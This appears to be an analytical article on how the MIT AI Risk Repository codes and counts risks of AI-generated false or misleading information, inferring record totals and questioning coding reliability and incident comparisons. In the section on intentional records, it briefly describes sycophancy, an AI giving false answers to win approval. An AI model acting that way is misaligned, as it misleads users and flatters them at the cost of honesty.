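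| Label | False or misleading information (3.1) | Pollution of information ecosystem (3.2) | Disinformation, surveillance, and influence (4.1) | All records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: AI | 87% | 36% | 11% | 42% |
| Entity: human | 4% | 23% | 72% | 38% |
| Entity: other | 9% | 41% | 17% | 20% |
| Intent: unintentional | 58% | 36% | 0% | 35% |
| Intent: intentional | 9% | 5% | 89% | 35% |
| Intent: other | 32% | 59% | 11% | 30% |
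| Timing: post-deployment | 75% | 77% | 90% | 62% |
| Timing: pre-deployment | 4% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Timing: other | 21% | 23% | 10% | 25% |

Slattery's team contrasts the 87% attributed to AI in 3.1 with 60% for privacy leaks, and concludes that authors are less consistent about who is responsible for privacy risks. But the definitions account for some of this difference. Subdomain 3.1 covers AI systems that inadvertently generate or spread falsehoods, so risks attributed to an AI system and described as accidental are the most likely to be placed there. Likewise, a subdomain about disinformation campaigns will contain mostly deliberate human acts. The figures for 3.2 are more informative because its definition doesn't specify who is at fault, and authors often leave the cause unclear.

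The 87% is also a poor guide to who is to blame when a chatbot gives a wrong answer. The team's coding guidance gives choosing poor training data as an example of a human cause. A false answer could therefore be coded as human if the source document traces it to that choice, or as AI if the document reports only that the model gave it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to either humans or AI simplifies cases in which the two interact.

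They make a similar point about timing, noting that developers often retrain and update a model after releasing it. If a chatbot recommends a withdrawn drug, the gap in its knowledge may come from its original training or from a failure to update it later. The share of records labelled pre-deployment, 4%, therefore doesn't measure how often falsehoods originate in development.

### The likely number of records

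The published tables give percentages for 3.1 but not the number of records. The percentages fit a total of 53, as this calculation shows.

| Label | Inferred records | Share of 53 | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 46 | 86.79% | 87% |
| Human | 2 | 3.77% | 4% |
| Other entity | 5 | 9.43% | 9% |
| Unintentional | 31 | 58.49% | 58% |
| Intentional | 5 | 9.43% | 9% |
| Other intent | 17 | 32.08% | 32% |
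| Post-deployment | 40 | 75.47% | 75% |
| Pre-deployment | 2 | 3.77% | 4% |
| Other timing | 11 | 20.75% | 21% |

The subdomain contains 3% of the database's 1,725 risks, a rounded figure that corresponds to between 44 and 60 records. Within that range, 53 is the only total that fits all the published percentages. With that total, records coded as both AI and unintentional would number 29, or 54.72%.

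PromptRiskDB's copy of the data partly supports this inference. It lists 48 records under 3.1, including 31 coded as unintentional, 5 as intentional, 40 as post-deployment and 2 as pre-deployment. These four counts match the inferred ones, but the total is five lower than expected. All five missing records would need to be coded "other" for both intent and timing. The copy may have omitted them, but the total remains an inference until someone filters the repository's own spreadsheet for 3.1.

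With so few records, small differences in the percentages mean little, because relabeling one record would move a share by almost two percentage points. The same arithmetic gives only 22 records for subdomain 3.2, where relabeling one would move a share by about five points.

### Intentional records in a category for accidents

About five records in subdomain 3.1 have the label "intentional", although it covers inadvertent falsehoods. This can happen because coders choose the subdomain and the intent separately. They choose the subdomain that best fits the record as a whole, but label the intent by whether the source presents the risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal.

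For example, a coder could put a record about sycophancy in 3.1 because the harm is a false belief, but mark it as intentional if the source presents the false answers as an expected result of seeking approval.

The published pairings of entity and intent suggest that only one of the five records lists a person acting intentionally as the cause. Two list an AI system, and two list an unclear or different cause. The record that lists a person is the most likely to belong in a different subdomain, but it might describe someone who pursued another goal and accepted that some output would be false.

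The five records labelled intentional in PromptRiskDB come from five different source documents, so the label does not reflect one unusual document. The sources include a survey of language-model trustworthiness by Liu and colleagues, a safety framework from a Chinese standards committee, and a study of real incidents by Li and colleagues.

Many more records, about 17, have "other" as their intent. Some of their source documents are safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models. A benchmark may list wrong medical advice as a type of bad answer without discussing why a model would give it, so a coder who follows its wording has no basis for assigning an intent. Four documents about benchmarks or safety tests supply half of the 12 "other" records in the copy.

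The three DeepMind taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues also show how much the coding depends on wording. They are closely related and cover much the same risk, but the copy labels all four of their records from 2021 and 2022 "unintentional" and the one from 2023 "other".

### How often the risk appears

Slattery and colleagues measure frequency as a share of all risk records and as a share of source documents. A document counts towards a subdomain if it has at least one record there.

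| Category | Share of risks, 2024 | Share of risks, 2026 | Share of documents, 2024 | Share of documents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information (3.1) | 5% | 3% | 39% | 37% |
| Pollution of information ecosystem (3.2) | 1% | 1% | 12% | 16% |
| Whole misinformation domain | 7% | 5% | 44% | 47% |

Subdomain 3.1's share of risks fell, but its number of records almost certainly rose, from between 35 and 42 in 2024 (5% of 777 risks) to about 53 now. It grew by at least a quarter, while the whole database more than doubled.

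Most records from the 31 source documents added since the 2024 preprint are about subjects other than false or misleading information. These documents supply only 15 of the 48 records in PromptRiskDB's copy of subdomain 3.1. One of them, by Gipiškis and colleagues, covers 20 of the 24 subdomains, more than any other document in the repository, but supplies one of those 15 records.

The share of risks also depends heavily on how finely authors divide the subject. Two surveys, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Cui and colleagues, supply 15 of the 48 records. If each had covered false information in a single entry, the copy would contain 35 records, but the same number of documents would mention the risk.

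The share of documents avoids this problem and has barely changed. The 2026 paper marks 27 source documents for 3.1, including 16 from the original collection and 11 newer ones. These 27 are 36.5% of all 74 documents, or 37.5% without the two documents with no risks the team could code. The published figure, 37%, is between the two.

Several of the 27 documents come from the same or overlapping groups, so they are not 27 independent judgements that the risk matters. Three are the DeepMind taxonomies, and two are successive versions of a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and research consortium. Another three are by overlapping groups of Chinese researchers. Authors who listed false information in one document will probably include it in the next.

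Fewer documents mention misinformation than any other domain, partly because of how the team drew the categories. Misinformation has only two subdomains, while the socioeconomic and environmental domain has six, which gives a document more ways to count toward it. The team also counts deliberate falsehoods in another domain, under the disinformation subdomain, which 51% of documents mention. Among the 24 subdomains, 3.1 ties with fraud for tenth by share of documents.

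These figures don't measure how likely or severe the risks are. The MIT AI Risk Initiative refers people who want to know which risks matter most to a separate expert survey.

### What the source documents call it

The 27 documents use several names for the risk. EPIC's record calls it "Misinformation", and the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy calls it "Disseminating false or misleading information". In its 2024 profile of generative AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation", meaning false content that a system states confidently. The most common category name in PromptRiskDB's copy is "Hallucinations".

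These names don't all cover the same cases. "Hallucination" and "confabulation" suggest that the system made something up, so they fit an invented court case better than an error that a chatbot repeated from a website. DeepMind's name covers both. The 37% figure combines documents that consider only invented content with documents that consider any false output, so we can't tell from it how many authors had the full scope of 3.1 in mind.

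### Comparison with reported incidents

The frequencies differ in reports of actual events. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page applies the repository's categories to a public collection of reports about harm from AI. As of July 2026, a language model had classified 988 incidents, and the page listed 105 of them (10.6%) under 3.1. That made 3.1 the fourth-largest subdomain, after lack of capability or robustness, fraud, and unfair discrimination.

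The count for 3.1 is probably out of date. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents but gives no figure for 3.1. Applying the old percentage would give about 170 incidents, but the mix seems to be changing. In the July data, 42% of incidents were intentional. In the larger set of roughly 1,200 summarised in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 51% were intentional. The tracker also attributes 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors. If deliberate misuse is growing faster than accidental falsehoods, 3.1's share of incidents will have fallen.

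The gap between 10.6% of incidents and 3% of risk records does not show that authors neglect false information, because a risk record is a category that someone chose to include in a framework, while an incident is an event that someone chose to report. A single record named "Hallucinations" could cover thousands of events. Adding another framework with many categories about weapons would lower the 3% without changing how often chatbots make mistakes.

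The incident figures have their own bias because reporting is voluntary. According to a presentation published by NIST, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. Someone who gets a slightly wrong answer about a tax rule may never notice, while a fake video of a politician is likely to make the news. The true number of accidental falsehoods could therefore be far higher than 105, and their share of all harmful events is unknown.

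The method of classification also differs. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a version of the language model Claude to summarise the reports on each incident and assign the subdomain, entity, intent and timing. The model then rates the severity of the harm in a separate step. Spot checks suggested that the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents might differ from a human's by one or two points. That figure does not measure errors in the subdomain, but Mylius says the tool misclassifies some incidents and calls the patterns in its results illustrative.

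### How reliable the coding is

Only one person coded each of the repository's own records, consulting the team where necessary. The team reports extensive calibration, in which members compare their decisions and settle differences, but the examples it describes concern selecting documents and extracting risks. In one exercise, two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 articles. This is reassuring about how documents were selected, but it doesn't show whether two people would give the same record the same labels.

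While developing the Causal Taxonomy, two coders had difficulty coding intent because the definitions were not specific enough, so the team wrote more detailed ones. These probably helped, but Slattery and colleagues publish no agreement rate for them.

Individual coding decisions can also affect the share of documents. In PromptRiskDB's copy, 19 of the 27 documents have only one record in 3.1. If a second coder moved that record to "Lack of capability or robustness", for example, the document would no longer count as mentioning false information. The 37% is therefore less reliable than it would be if most documents had several records in the subdomain. It could also be too low, since coders may have placed records that belong in 3.1 elsewhere.

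Slattery and colleagues acknowledge the lack of double coding and recommend a test with coders from outside their team, but no such test of the 3.1 labels seems to exist.

The closest test of the subdomains used incidents instead of risk records. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents, then agreed on final labels. The researchers compared these with the labels chosen by eight language models. On the causal labels, every model matched the final labels more often than the reviewers had matched each other. On subdomains, some models fell short of the reviewers' rate of agreement by about one incident, which the researchers considered too small a difference to matter. They plan a larger study and will then reclassify the whole incident database, so the count of 105 may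 change if old incidents are relabelled.

This pilot is weak evidence about 3.1 because only one of its ten incidents was about misinformation. The sample included one incident from each of the seven domains, plus three more from domains other than misinformation.
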